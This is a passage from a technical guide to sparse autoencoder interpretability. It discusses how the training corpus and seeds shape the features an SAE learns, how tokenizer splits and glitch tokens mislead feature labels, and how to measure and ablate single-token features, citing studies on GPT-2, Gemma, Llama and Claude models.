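With one run per corpus, the probability that such a difference arises by chance can be as high as 25%. With two runs per corpus, the maximum is 6.3%, and with three it is 1.6%. These figures assume that the runs are independent and that the researcher chose the feature beforehand. Someone who searches all 32,768 features for a difference could find hundreds by chance, even with three runs per corpus.

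Three SAEs trained on chat text recovered the refusal direction better than the chat model's Pile SAE, so the refusal result rests on more than a single pair of runs. One was trained on the chat model's activations, one on the base model's, and one on users' instructions alone, which came to only 100 million tokens. Without a second Pile SAE trained on the chat model, the comparison can't rule out that the first was an unlucky run.

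The result is also more credible because the refusal experiment used ReLU SAEs, which Paulo and Belrose found to be more reproducible than TopK SAEs. They mention earlier work in which smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 shared more than 90% of their features.

Random variation between training runs affects some conclusions more than others. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* compared 96 TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. Features that almost never reappeared fired on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the most stable ones, and removing the unstable features hardly changed the reconstruction. The seed alone is therefore unlikely to cause a six-point difference in explained variance, but it could easily determine whether one rare feature appears. This matters because researchers usually choose specialized text to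 find rare features.

The amount of training text has to match as well. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, a BatchTopK SAE for Gemma 2 2B trained on 5 million tokens recovered only 2% of the features of one trained on 500 million, by the same 0.7 standard. An SAE trained on 50 million tokens recovered 29%. At both smaller sizes, reconstruction was already close to that of the 500-million-token SAE. If a small specialist corpus and a large general one give different features, the difference in corpus size may explain it.

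The way researchers sample activations from a single corpus may also affect the results. The same study compared random sampling with a method that picks activations far apart from one another. The spread-out samples gave better label scores in 79% of comparisons but generally worse reconstruction. They also contained more unusually large activations. At 5 million tokens, the average norm of the sampled vectors was 29% greater than in the full stream.

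### Four choices and their costs

SAEs are usually trained on a broad mix of web text, books and code. This mix suits general exploration, but its main drawback is that rare concepts require a large SAE, which in turn needs more varied text. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) held the total amount of training fixed and varied how many of the activations were distinct. With the largest amount of training they tested, explained variance stopped improving at 20 to 40 million distinct activations for an SAE with 16,000 features and at 160 to 320 million for one with 128,000, which is roughly 1,200 to 2,500 per feature in both cases.

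Beyond that point, repeating old activations worked almost as well as collecting new ones. But repetition cannot add a missing concept, and a concept that occurs once per 100 million tokens would probably be missing from a store of 40 million. Its absence would barely change explained variance, so a plateau in that measure does not show that the SAE has learned the rare features.

A researcher interested in one subject can instead train only on text about it. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs for two Gemma 2 models on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. These SAEs explained 15–20% more variance than those of Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's general-purpose collection. The paper's examples include features for taste sensations and infectious mononucleosis, while the Gemma Scope features it lists for comparison respond to "often",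 forms of "get" and the articles "a" and "an".

The amount of training data cannot explain this advantage. According to *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), the Gemma Scope SAEs for the smaller model were trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens, at least 80 times as many. The format of the text might explain part of the advantage. About 94% of the medical examples came from one collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and O'Neill and colleagues gave all their sources a uniform layout. An SAE can gain explained variance by learning how exam questions are written, so clinical notes would be a better test of whether it has learned medicine.

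Label scores don't separate the two collections either. The taste feature scored 0.94 and the feature for "often" scored 0.98. One of the medical features, called "Lapse Feature", has examples about a prolapsed heart valve and a prolapsed uterus. Its name suggests that it may respond to a fragment of the word "prolapse" rather than to a medical condition.

SAEs trained on narrow text also tend to divide concepts more finely. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a single San Francisco feature in the smallest SAE split into two in the middle-sized one and eleven in the largest. Restricting the corpus should have a similar effect without a larger dictionary, because the same number of features covers only one subject. The refusal experiment may offer a small example, since the chat SAE had two features for the end of a harmful request, one of which often fired on sexual content. A researcher who tests only one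 such feature would underestimate how much of the concept the SAE has captured.

O'Neill and colleagues argue the opposite, that narrow training reduces fragmentation. Their main evidence is better reconstruction and features with clearer medical meanings, neither of which measures fragmentation. They also trained SAEs with up to a million features on 49 million tokens, which leaves 47 tokens per feature in the largest. In the scaling study, explained variance levelled off at a far higher number of tokens per feature, although that study didn't test medical text.

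Oversampling is a compromise in which the researcher keeps the broad corpus and adds extra text on one subject. Suppose a type of request occurs once per 10,000 tokens of chat, and chat makes up 1% of the corpus. The request then occurs once per million tokens overall. If the threshold from Claude 3 Sonnet also held for an SAE with 32,768 live features, the request would have to occur about once per 33,000 tokens, so chat would have to grow to about 30% of the corpus. Everything else would become about 30% less frequent, and some concepts near the threshold would lose their features. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports, as a preliminary result, that adding text related to biological weapons gave an SAE more features on that subject.

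Fine-tuning an existing SAE takes less compute than training a new one, but it can destroy what the SAE already does well. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) adapted an SAE for Qwen 2.5 7B to United Nations debates, using a billion tokens for each method.

| Method | Variance explained on general text | Variance explained on UN debates |
|---|---|---|
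| Original SAE | 0.719 | 0.693 |
| Fine-tune every feature | 0.515 | 0.850 |
| Add 1,024 features and train only those | 0.716 | 0.774 |
| Train a separate SAE of 1,024 features on the original's errors | 0.719 | 0.774 |

Full fine-tuning gave the best result on the debates and by far the worst on general text. It also raised the number of active features per token on general text from 50 to 81. The separate SAE avoided the decline on general text, but adding features avoided nearly all of it too.

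Either kind of addition also leaves the original features' weights unchanged, so those features fire exactly as before and their labels stay as accurate as they were. Full fine-tuning can change which text a feature responds to, so its old label needs to be tested again.

The gain also depends on how badly the original SAE covered the new text. On Russian text, the same Qwen SAE explained 0.455 of the variance, and a separate SAE trained on its errors raised this to 0.725.

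### What recent releases used

Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2 in December, with SAEs for Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) report in *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* that they trained the base-model SAEs on text from the same distribution as Gemma 3's pretraining data. For the chat models, they fine-tuned those SAEs on conversations. The users' prompts came from two public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and OpenAssistant, and the Gemma models wrote the replies. The chat logs in the refusal experiment, by contrast, contained replies from many other models.

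Unless they note otherwise, McDougall and colleagues evaluated the SAEs on pretraining text, so the published quality figures are a poor guide to how the fine-tuned versions perform on chat. For selected layers, the release includes SAEs trained from extra random seeds at one combination of dictionary size and sparsity, so researchers can check results there against a second training run. The first Gemma Scope doesn't allow this check, because its makers told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in it started from the same seed.

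*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) studied reasoning in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with transcoders, relatives of the SAE that learn to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. It trained them on 10 billion tokens of the web corpus RedPajama-V2. This pairs a chat model with general text, as the less successful SAE in the refusal experiment did, so failing to find a feature for some step of reasoning would be weak evidence that the model lacks one.

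*Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) drew 10 billion tokens from each base model's pretraining corpus. But the mixture of text in a corpus can change during pretraining, as it did for SmolLM2-1.7B, whose transcoders were trained only on the final stage's mixture. A concept that was common early in pretraining and rare at the end could then be well represented in the model but have no feature in the transcoder. In its comparisons across sparsity levels, the paper also trained each sparse coder with three seeds and reported the variation between them, which gives readers some basis for judging whether a difference is due to chance.

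## Recognising features that follow the tokenizer's splits

The tokenizer first splits any text used to train a sparse autoencoder, and some features follow those splits more closely than they follow any concept. These features are easy to mislabel because a list of activating examples shows ordinary text with a few characters highlighted, and the reader has to infer what the feature represents.

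### The three base64 features

Base64 encodes binary data as text using 64 characters, which are the uppercase and lowercase letters, the ten digits, + and /. Bricken and colleagues found base64 features in SAEs of different sizes, all trained on the same one-layer transformer. The SAE with 512 features had one, which seemed to fire on every token of base64 strings. The SAE with 4,096 features had three, which together fired on about the same tokens.

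One of the three features fired mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. The model thus seems to distinguish letters from digits within encoded data, which is strange because a digit in a random string should not help predict the next character. Bricken and colleagues therefore compared the two features' effects on the model's output. Both promoted largely the same tokens, except that the digit feature promoted digits much less than the letter feature did.

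The likely cause is the tokenizer, which merges neighbouring digits. It cuts "Bq89mp" like this:

`Bq | 89 | mp`

The tokenizer never produces `Bq | 8 | 9 | mp`. If the current token is a single digit, the next token can't be a digit, because the tokenizer would have joined the two.

In a simplified calculation, a model predicting random base64 lowers its prediction error by ln(64/54), about 0.17, each time it rules out digits after a lone digit. A model that instead spreads its prediction evenly over all 64 characters wastes the 10/64, or about 16%, that it assigns to digits. The advantage would disappear with a tokenizer that gives every digit its own token, as Qwen's does.

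The remaining feature fired on no obvious set of characters, but it responded particularly to the token "ICAgICAg". Four base64 characters encode three bytes, and "ICAg" encodes three spaces, so this token encodes six spaces. Following this clue, Bricken and colleagues decoded the top examples for all three features. The examples for this feature contained stretches of ordinary text, unlike those for the letter and digit features. This is unlikely to be chance, since only 95 of the 256 possible bytes are printable characters in ASCII, the basic code for English text. Eight random base64 characters would decode to six printable ones about 0.3% of the time.

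So the feature that looked arbitrary tracked the content of the encoded data, while the digit feature, which had an obvious label, was probably a separate feature because of the tokenizer. Judging them by how tidy their examples looked would have misclassified both.

### Words of several tokens

Llama 2's tokenizer cuts "northeastern" into four tokens:

`␣n | ort | he | astern`

Llama-2-7b's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". If a feature represents the whole word but fires on the last token, "astern", a nautical term for "behind", will be highlighted in the examples, and a researcher might label the feature as being about ships. The same tokenizer splits "patrolling" into "pat" and "rolling", so a researcher might label a feature for that word as being about motion. Both splits are from *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht,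 Atkinson and colleagues, 2024).

Word-level features often fire on the last token, because a model that reads from left to right can't identify the word earlier. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) took 10,000 English words that Llama 2 splits into two to four tokens. They made nonsense words by shuffling the fragments, keeping typical beginnings and endings in place. A simple classifier could tell real words from nonsense with up to 89% accuracy using the activations at the last fragment. At the second-to-last fragment of longer words, its accuracy was only 61%, compared with 50% for guessing.

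They also copied the activation at a word's last fragment into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. With activations from layers 5 to 7 of Llama 2 7B, the model produced the complete word 64% of the time. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's activation worked, so a researcher can't assume that every word has this kind of representation.

The last fragment also loses information about its own spelling. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes to recover the current and preceding tokens from activations in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. The probes' accuracy fell sharply within the early layers on the last token of a word or name, but not at other positions. In a name such as "Star Wars", the activation at " Wars" may soon contain little information about either token that a linear probe can read. If so, the highlighted characters are a poor guide to what the activation contains.

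Feucht and colleagues tried to use this loss to list the units that a model treats as words. The method found less than 2% of the multi-token words in their test text, so it can't show whether a particular feature represents a whole word.

A more direct check is to test the feature on other words that end in the same token. A detector for the ending "rolling" fires on that token wherever it occurs, whereas a feature for patrolling also depends on the fragment before it. If the feature doesn't fire on any other word with that ending, it isn't a suffix detector.

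### Spaces, capitals and digits

A label that mentions only spelling may indicate that a feature follows the tokenizer's splits. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, features that rarely reappeared in other training runs were more likely to have labels about substrings, capitals or punctuation. A classifier using only the words of the label could separate them from stable features with 88% accuracy. However, features that depend on spelling are also commonly given labels about meaning.

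**Leading spaces.** A vocabulary often contains the same word twice, once with a space in front and once without. *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies* (2026) calls this duplication a known problem. The two entries have separate vectors, and models do not treat them as interchangeable. In *Lost in Space* (2025), answer formats that began with a space gave better results than otherwise identical formats without one.

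Bricken and colleagues describe a feature for the token " P", which fires where the tokenizer has split off the first letter of a word, as in `␣P | attern`. If the display trims the space, the feature seems to respond to words beginning with P. It would not activate on " People" if the vocabulary has a token for the whole word. It probably would not activate on a "P" straight after a bracket either, because that is a different token from " P".

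**Capital letters.** Llama 2 splits "Hawaii" into two tokens and "hawaii" into four:

`␣Hawai | i`

`␣ha | w | ai | i`

A feature that fires on the first token of "Hawaii" but not on "hawaii" may only be responding to the token " Hawai", which the lowercase spelling doesn't contain. The feature may then appear to recognise proper names by their capitals.

**Digit grouping.** Llama 3.1 groups digits in threes from the left, as GPT-4 does, so 1000000 becomes `100 | 000 | 0`. The token "100" also begins 1000, 10000 and 100000. A researcher who saw a feature fire on all of these might call it "powers of ten". A detector for the token "100" would fire on the same numbers, but it would also fire on 1003 and miss 1,000 written with a comma.

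### Glitch tokens

Some vocabulary entries hardly ever appear in the model's training text. Developers train the tokenizer separately, often on different data, so a username that was common in the tokenizer's corpus can get its own token even if it is nearly absent from the model's training text. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp". People call such entries glitch tokens because they can trigger garbled or unrelated output.

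*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) gives a way to detect tokens that a model rarely or never saw in training, using only the model's weights. Each token has an input vector, which the model looks up when it reads the token, and an output vector, which it uses to predict the token. Some models use the same vector for both. In models that keep them separate, the input vector of an unseen token tends to stay short or shrink towards zero. The output vectors of tokens that are never the correct next token all move in a similar direction during training, so they end up close to the output vectors of vocabulary entries known to be unused.

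Land and Bartolo tested the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary by prompting the model to repeat each token. They counted a token as under-trained if the model's probability of producing it stayed below 1%. Typically, 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary met this criterion.

The same tokenizer can produce many more glitch tokens in one model than in another. GPT-NeoX 20B and its tokenizer were both trained on the Pile, and the model had 10 confirmed glitch tokens. OLMo v1.7 7B uses nearly the same tokenizer but was trained on different data, and it had 178. A list of glitch tokens from one model is therefore not enough for another, even if they share a vocabulary.

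These undertrained tokens can mislead a researcher who checks a label by listing the tokens that a feature promotes. The tokens' output vectors point in similar directions, so a feature with a small component along that direction can raise or lower all their logits. In GPT-J, the list might show " SolidGoldMagikarp", " externalToEVA" and " attRot", and the researcher might label the feature "usernames and code identifiers". But the tokens would appear together because they all lack training. Bricken and colleagues excluded extremely rare tokens when they plotted their features' effects.

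*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer models still have the problem, but its figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones. It counts a token as a glitch if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. By that definition, 17.2% of the vocabulary of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct qualifies. Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 glitch tokens, or 0.4%, in the related Llama 3 8B. A model can use a word correctly and still miscount its letters, so the larger figure is no reason to distrust a sixth of all activating examples.

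### A token-length feature that does real work

A feature can depend entirely on the tokenizer and still be part of how the model solves a problem. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text with a fixed line width, such as old emails and source code. The model has to track how many characters are on the line, but its input is a list of token numbers that don't include each token's length.

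The computation runs roughly as follows:

1. In the first layer, features fire according to the number of characters in the current token.
2. Attention heads in the first two layers estimate how many characters have appeared since the last line break. They start from the number of tokens, at about four characters each, and correct for unusually long or short ones. Ten features represent the result, each covering a range such as 35 to 55 characters.
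3. Other attention heads compare this count with the width of earlier lines to estimate the space remaining.
4. Later features combine the space remaining with the length of the likely next word, and promote a line break if the word won't fit.

In one prompt, the lines were at most 50 characters wide and the current line had 42. The expected continuation, " aluminum.", needed ten characters but only eight were left, so the model predicted a line break.

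Gurnee and colleagues tested the account by changing the activations. When they removed the six dimensions that carry the character count, the model's errors rose substantially only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the count with the average activation for a different count changed whether the model broke the line.

They also used these findings to mislead the model. The string "@@" marks positions in code diffs, where counting may need to restart. Inserting it into the prompt without changing the line's length drew attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of the other 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect.

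These experiments intervened on the character count and the space remaining, but didn't remove the token-length features. The evidence that those features feed the count is less direct. It comes from tracing the model's weights and the connections between features, and it fits the later steps well.

Despite this finding, a careless label can still be wrong. "Long words" would be an inaccurate label for a token-length feature, because a tokenizer like Llama 2's splits the twelve-letter word "northeastern" into pieces of at most six letters. "Long tokens" would be accurate and would also explain what the feature is for.

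Gurnee and colleagues saw dozens of features that were vaguely about line breaks and couldn't tell them apart by reading activating examples. The differences became clear when they wrapped the same prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters in steps of five and plotted each feature's activation against the character count. A researcher who suspects that a feature follows some property of tokens can do the same, varying that property in small steps.

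### Checking the token IDs and the variants

The easiest first check is to print the token IDs (the numbers of the vocabulary entries) beside the activating examples. Text on a screen hides leading spaces and the boundaries between fragments, and it can hide whole tokens. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku receives some tokens with no visible text, including one that means "capitalise the first letter of the next token", and some line-break features fire on these tokens.

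Similar strings can have very different token IDs. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) lists Gemma 2's token IDs for "This is a string, or is it?" before and after changing the case of some letters. The number of tokens rises from ten to fourteen, and only five of the original ten remain: the start marker, " a", the comma, " or" and the question mark.

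Land and Bartolo's test for unreachable tokens also helps here. It converts a token to text, runs the tokenizer on that text, and checks whether the same ID comes back. If it doesn't, ordinary text will never produce the token. The test doesn't work for tokens that hold only part of a character, such as half of an Arabic letter.

The next check is to compare the word with and without the leading space, in lowercase and capitals, and with a small typo. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) points out that GPT-4's tokenizer gives variants of "strawberry" different token sequences. The model must learn that they all spell the same word. For each variant, the researcher should record the feature's highest activation anywhere in the word, because the last fragment may not always be in the same place.

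A feature that fires on all the variants is unlikely to be tied to one token, but if it misses some, the reason is harder to identify because a variant changes more than the tokens. Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, put the relevant words of a prompt in capitals or alternating case and the rest in lowercase. Attention shifted towards those words in every text model they tested that doesn't reason at length before answering. Capitals may work as emphasis, but they also change how words are split into tokens, and the study doesn't fully separate the two effects.

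Misspellings cause a similar problem. Kaplan and colleagues measured how often the activation at the end of an altered word was closest to the vector of the original single-token word. In Llama 2 7B, this happened for about 40% of misspelled words and more than 80% of correctly spelled words that they had artificially split. A feature may fail to activate on a misspelled word because the model didn't recognise the word.

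### Feeding the same string under another split

Splitting the same string differently changes only the tokens. For example, if "northeastern" normally ends in the token "astern", a researcher could instead feed it to the model as " north" and "eastern", provided both are in the vocabulary. A word-level feature should then fire on "eastern", while a detector for the token "astern" should stop firing.

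Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, argue that splitting the same text into different tokens is an unusually clean way to vary a prompt. But in OLMo 2 7B, new splits still moved the activation at the end of a prompt away from its usual value. The shift shrank during training but never disappeared, and in the final layer the average shift grew. A modest drop in a feature's activation is therefore normal, and the final layer is a poor place to run the test.

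The harder problem is that some splits fail. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, fed Llama 2 7B thousands of words both as the usual single token and in two pieces. They compared the activation at the last piece with that of the whole-word token near the end of the model, using cosine similarity:

| Split | Similarity to the whole word |
|---|---|
| fo + lder | 0.94 |
| po + or | 0.91 |
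| fo + od | 0.51 |
| err + or | 0.48 |

The similarity is a good guide to how the model behaves. Its top prediction for the next token matched its top prediction when given the whole word 78% of the time for the fifth of splits with the highest similarity, and 24% of the time for the lowest fifth.

Researchers can't pick good splits by eye. When Busigin and Pinter cut "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced", the model predicted nearly the same continuations as usual. When they cut it into "advance" and "d", which looks more natural, the model predicted "raft" and "iet", as though the "d" had started a new word such as "draft" or "diet". A feature for advanced technology might well not activate on that second split, but this wouldn't show whether its label is correct. Before testing a feature on a split, researchers should check that the split gives a high similarity, and discard it if it doesn't.

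The same study explains that "fo" works in one word and fails in another because the outcome depends on both pieces of the word. An attention layer near the start of the model passes a weak signal from the earlier piece to the last one, and the MLP layer combines it with the last piece's own vector. Across twelve models, this process took one to five layers in those with rotary position encoding, which marks positions by rotating vectors inside attention, and five to ten layers in those that learn a separate vector for each position.

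A feature in an earlier layer may fail the test because the model hasn't yet combined the word's pieces. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) supports this with experiments on words split into single characters. Blocking attention between a word's characters from the early layers onwards made the word harder to recover and substantially lowered accuracy. Blocking it only in later layers had much less effect.

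Kaplan and colleagues' figure of more than 80% for split words, in the best layer, is a rough guide to how often a word-level feature should fire. In that layer, such a feature should fire on about four-fifths of these splits, while a detector for the original token should fire on almost none, so a result of 75% is not evidence against the word-level label.

That figure comes from English words and one model. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) shows that the baseline must be remeasured for other languages. It is also best to avoid very fine splits. Zheng and colleagues found that performance generally fell as the pieces got smaller, and that models seem to treat unusual splits as misspellings, so the test may activate features for typing errors or careless writing that are unrelated to the word.

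The test works in reverse for glitch tokens, because the usual token is the faulty one. In an example from Tang and colleagues, a model described "fortawesome", a single token, as a game about building forts, but correctly described an icon library when the string was "fort awesome". Their method keeps the text the same but splits it into different tokens, and it repaired 85% of glitch tokens on average across ten models. If a feature for icon libraries doesn't fire on "fortawesome" as one token but does fire when the researcher splits it, the token is at fault.

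One failed alternative split isn't enough to rule out the tokenizer's split as the cause. When Tang and colleagues undid only the last merge of each glitch token, they repaired 37% of the tokens in a Llama model and 41% in a Qwen model. Undoing one more level of merges lowered the Llama figure to 33% and raised the Qwen figure to 44%. Their full method did better because it searched for the best split of each token separately.

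### Comparing effects on the output

The last check is how the feature affects the model's predictions. For the base64 features, the useful evidence was how two lists of promoted tokens differed, which the digit feature's list alone would not have shown.

The output can also show that a signal on a meaningless fragment carries the meaning of a whole word. Kaplan and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B for the capitals of countries whose names are single tokens. Accuracy was 95% with the name intact and 88% with it split in two. They then removed the MLP outputs that carried the country's name at the last fragment, which affected about 5% of the layers. Accuracy fell to 41%, compared with 74% when they removed the same number of MLP outputs at random.

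A researcher can run the same comparison on a feature by removing it under both the usual split and a new one that works. If a feature labelled "France" represents the country, removing it should make "Paris" less likely under both splits. If removing it mainly changes which fragment comes next, and that effect disappears under the new split, the label should describe the token.

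## Measuring how many features only register the current token

Some features fire on one word and represent nothing beyond it. They are easy to label but reveal little about the model, because it already receives that word as input. An SAE made up mostly of such features would do little more than restate the text. Estimates of their share vary widely, even for the same SAEs on GPT-2 small, where one study estimates 35–45% and the figures in another imply 0.12%.

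### Why training produces token features

In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) trace these features to an imbalance in the training text, where a few tokens and short phrases are extremely common. In the web corpus OpenWebText, roughly 2,000 short token sequences occur more than a million times as often as an arbitrary one.

An activation depends on all the text before it, so the same token gives a different vector in every document. Frequent tokens would therefore produce token features only if those vectors were similar. Dooms and Wilhelm tested this by comparing the activation at the end of each of about 38,000 prompts, all 128 tokens long, with the activations that each vocabulary entry produces on its own. In every layer and model they tested, the closest match was the prompt's last token, or a near-identical variant, more than 20% of the time. One of the models, Gemma 2B, has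 about 256,000 vocabulary entries, so a match would almost never occur by chance.

An SAE therefore receives nearly the same vector each time a common token appears, and a feature for that token lowers the loss at every occurrence. Consistent with this, the GPT-2 SAEs reconstructed common tokens more accurately than rare ones in layers 5, 8 and 11.

Two vectors can be close and still affect the model's output differently. A longer blog post, also called *Tokenized SAEs*, says that replacing an activation with the one for its last few tokens would not preserve the model's predictions. Information from earlier text may take up only a small part of the vector, so squared error gives it little weight, but it can still matter a great deal to the output.

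### Two counts of the same SAEs

In res-jb, a public collection of SAEs for GPT-2 small, an estimated 35–45% of features reconstruct common single tokens. Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs of tokens, so the two groups overlap.

For their most detailed count, in layer 8, they gave the model each vocabulary entry on its own and recorded which features fired. About 76% of features fired on at least one lone token. For 39% of those (30% of all features in the layer), this test predicted the token that activates the feature most strongly in longer text. For 66% (50% of all features), it predicted at least one of the activating tokens. They also examined the first 21 features by hand. Nine responded to a single token, such as "told" or "With", and four to a small set of tokens, such as "weeks", "months" and "years".

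Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, used a much stricter definition. They analysed 3.9 million features from six models on Neuronpedia. For each feature, they took the 20 tokens with the strongest activations and calculated two numbers:

$$\text{gap}=\frac{v_1-v_2}{v_1}\qquad\qquad \text{purity}=\frac{\max_w n_w}{20}$$

Here $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the two highest activations, and $n_w$ is the number of the 20 places that the word $w$ fills, counting capitalised and spaced variants as the same word. To count as single-token, a feature must have a gap of at least 0.3, a purity of at least 0.6, and a top token that is a complete word with a leading space.

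Cho and colleagues report that 1.48% of features meet these conditions in GPT-2 small, 0.47% in Gemma 2 2B and 0.14% in Gemma 2 9B. These percentages are easy to misread because they divide a count over all layers by the number of features in one layer. In GPT-2 small, 364 features across 12 layers met the conditions, which is 1.48% of the 24,576 features in one layer but 0.12% of the 294,912 features in all layers. By the same calculation, the figure for Gemma 2 9B corresponds to about 23 features out of 688,128, or 0.003%.

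The Gemma figures are also less reliable than the GPT-2 one. The paper gives 0.50% for the first layer of Gemma 2 2B alone, more than the 0.47% it gives for the whole model, probably because it mixes two detection methods. The second method selects features whose direction points towards one token's input vector, and it admits at most the top 1% of features in each layer. It finds 2,626 features in Gemma 2 2B and 3,759 in Gemma 2 9B, or 0.62% and 0.55% of the total. Because of the 1% limit, this method can't show whether single-token features become rarer in larger models.

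The contrast between the two studies is sharpest in layer 8 of GPT-2. Dooms and Wilhelm found nine features for single tokens among the first 21, whereas Cho and colleagues found one in the entire layer. Three differences in definition contribute to this:

- **Groups of words.** A feature for "weeks", "months" and "years" responds strongly to single tokens, so it counts for Dooms and Wilhelm. No one word fills 60% of its top places, so it fails the purity test.
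- **Word fragments.** Without the complete-word rule, 4,227 GPT-2 features would have passed instead of 364.
- **The gap.** A feature that fires equally strongly on "Paris" and " Paris" has a gap of zero and fails, although its purity could be perfect.

The gap is probably the main reason in layer 8, since "told" and "With" are complete words. The complete-word rule cannot explain the whole difference, because only 4.4% of all GPT-2 features passed even without it and with the loosest thresholds that Cho and colleagues tried.

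The larger estimate better measures how much of an SAE responds to individual tokens, while the smaller one better measures how many features respond far more strongly to one word than to anything else. But the larger estimate includes some features that do more than register a token. For example, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge might fire on the token " Bridge" alone, but much more strongly on the full name.

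### Token concentration and entropy

A graded measure avoids the need for a cut-off. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) used token concentration, the share of a feature's total activation that falls on its 30 most activating tokens. They studied features that fire much more strongly on reasoning text than on other text, then inserted those features' top tokens into unrelated text.

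Activation entropy takes the whole distribution into account. *TopK Language Models* (2025) defines it for neurons, and the same formula works for features. If $p_t$ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token $t$, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\ln p_t$$

The entropy $H$ of a feature's activation across tokens is zero if the feature fires on only one token, and it rises as the activation spreads over more. The exponential, $e^H$, is easier to interpret because it is the number of tokens that would give the same entropy if the feature divided its activation equally among them. Researchers also use entropy to compare trained models with random ones.

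Suppose a feature fires 160 times in a sample, as follows. The numbers are invented.

| Token | Times fired | Mean activation | Share of total activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| " bridge" | 30 | 8 | 48% |
| " Bridge" | 10 | 8 | 16% |
| " bridges" | 10 | 6 | 12% |
| " tunnel" | 5 | 2 | 2% |
| " ferry" | 5 | 2 | 2% |
| 100 other tokens | 1 each | 1 | 0.2% each |

The top 30 tokens are the five named tokens and 25 of the others, so token concentration is 0.80 + 25 × 0.002 = 0.85. The entropy is 2.30, equivalent to about ten equally active tokens. If " bridge" and " Bridge" both reach exactly 8, the gap is zero and the feature would fail the test that Cho and colleagues use, even though 76% of its activation falls on forms of one word.

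Papers also define entropy differently, so they can report very different values for the same feature. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* counts how often a feature fires on each token, regardless of how strongly. This raises the bridge feature's entropy to 4.05, equivalent to about 57 tokens, because the 100 weak activations count as much as any others.

The same study found a group of low-entropy features that reappeared in other training runs, so low entropy doesn't mean that a feature is an accident of one run. The features in this group responded to single words or close synonyms.

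A feature with low entropy can still depend on context. One that fires on " bridge" only in texts about dentistry would have an entropy of zero and a concentration of 1, even though it depends on the surrounding text. Both measures are computed only from the places where the feature fires, so a researcher should also check how often the token appears without activating it. A feature that fires on 30 of the 31 occurrences of " bridge" in a sample is a token detector, whereas one that fires on 30 of 3,000 depends on something besides the token.

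### Whether the model uses these features

A feature that only registers a token might still matter to the model's computation, as the token-length features in Claude 3.5 Haiku appear to. To test this, Cho and colleagues ablated features by subtracting each feature's contribution from the residual stream wherever it fired, then measured the change in the model's raw score, or logit, for that feature's token. For comparison, they ablated other features of similar strength from the same SAE.

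The token's logit fell significantly more than in the comparison group in 178 of 208 layers across seven combinations of model and SAE. The table includes LlamaScope, a public SAE collection for Llama models. The table's last column shows how often the token's rank stayed within a factor of two when the researchers read predictions directly from the ablated layer.

| Model and SAEs | Layers with a significant drop | Median change in logit | Token kept its rank |
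|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | −0.002 | 71% |
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.005 | 68% |
| Gemma 2 9B, Gemma Scope | 42 of 42 | −0.006 | 62% |
| Gemma 3 1B, Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 | −0.003 | 91% |
| Gemma 3 1B, BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.027 | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | −0.374 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B, LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | −0.003 | 96% |

The effect is real but usually small. A change of −0.002 lowers the token's odds by about 0.2%, and even −0.374, by far the largest median, lowers them by about 31%. The average effect is larger in late layers. With Gemma Scope on Gemma 2 2B, the mean change was −0.26 in the last quarter of the layers and −0.02 in the first quarter.

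The experiment also measured something narrower than the word "necessary" in the paper's title suggests. At the position of " Paris", the model predicts the next token, so the test measured the score for a second " Paris" straight after the first. Words seldom repeat like this, and a lower score for the repetition needn't make the model's predictions worse. The experiment shows that these features affect the output, but not that the model needs them.

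The features' directions explain part of the effect. Cho and colleagues chose features for this experiment whose directions point towards a token's vector, and removing such a direction could lower the token's logit whatever the feature does. They therefore compared these features with the most closely aligned features outside the single-token group. The single-token features still had a significantly larger effect in eight of the nine layers tested. But in layer 1 of Llama 3.1 8B, removing the comparison features lowered the logit by 1.32 on average, compared with 1.91 for the single-token features, even though the comparison features were much less closely aligned.

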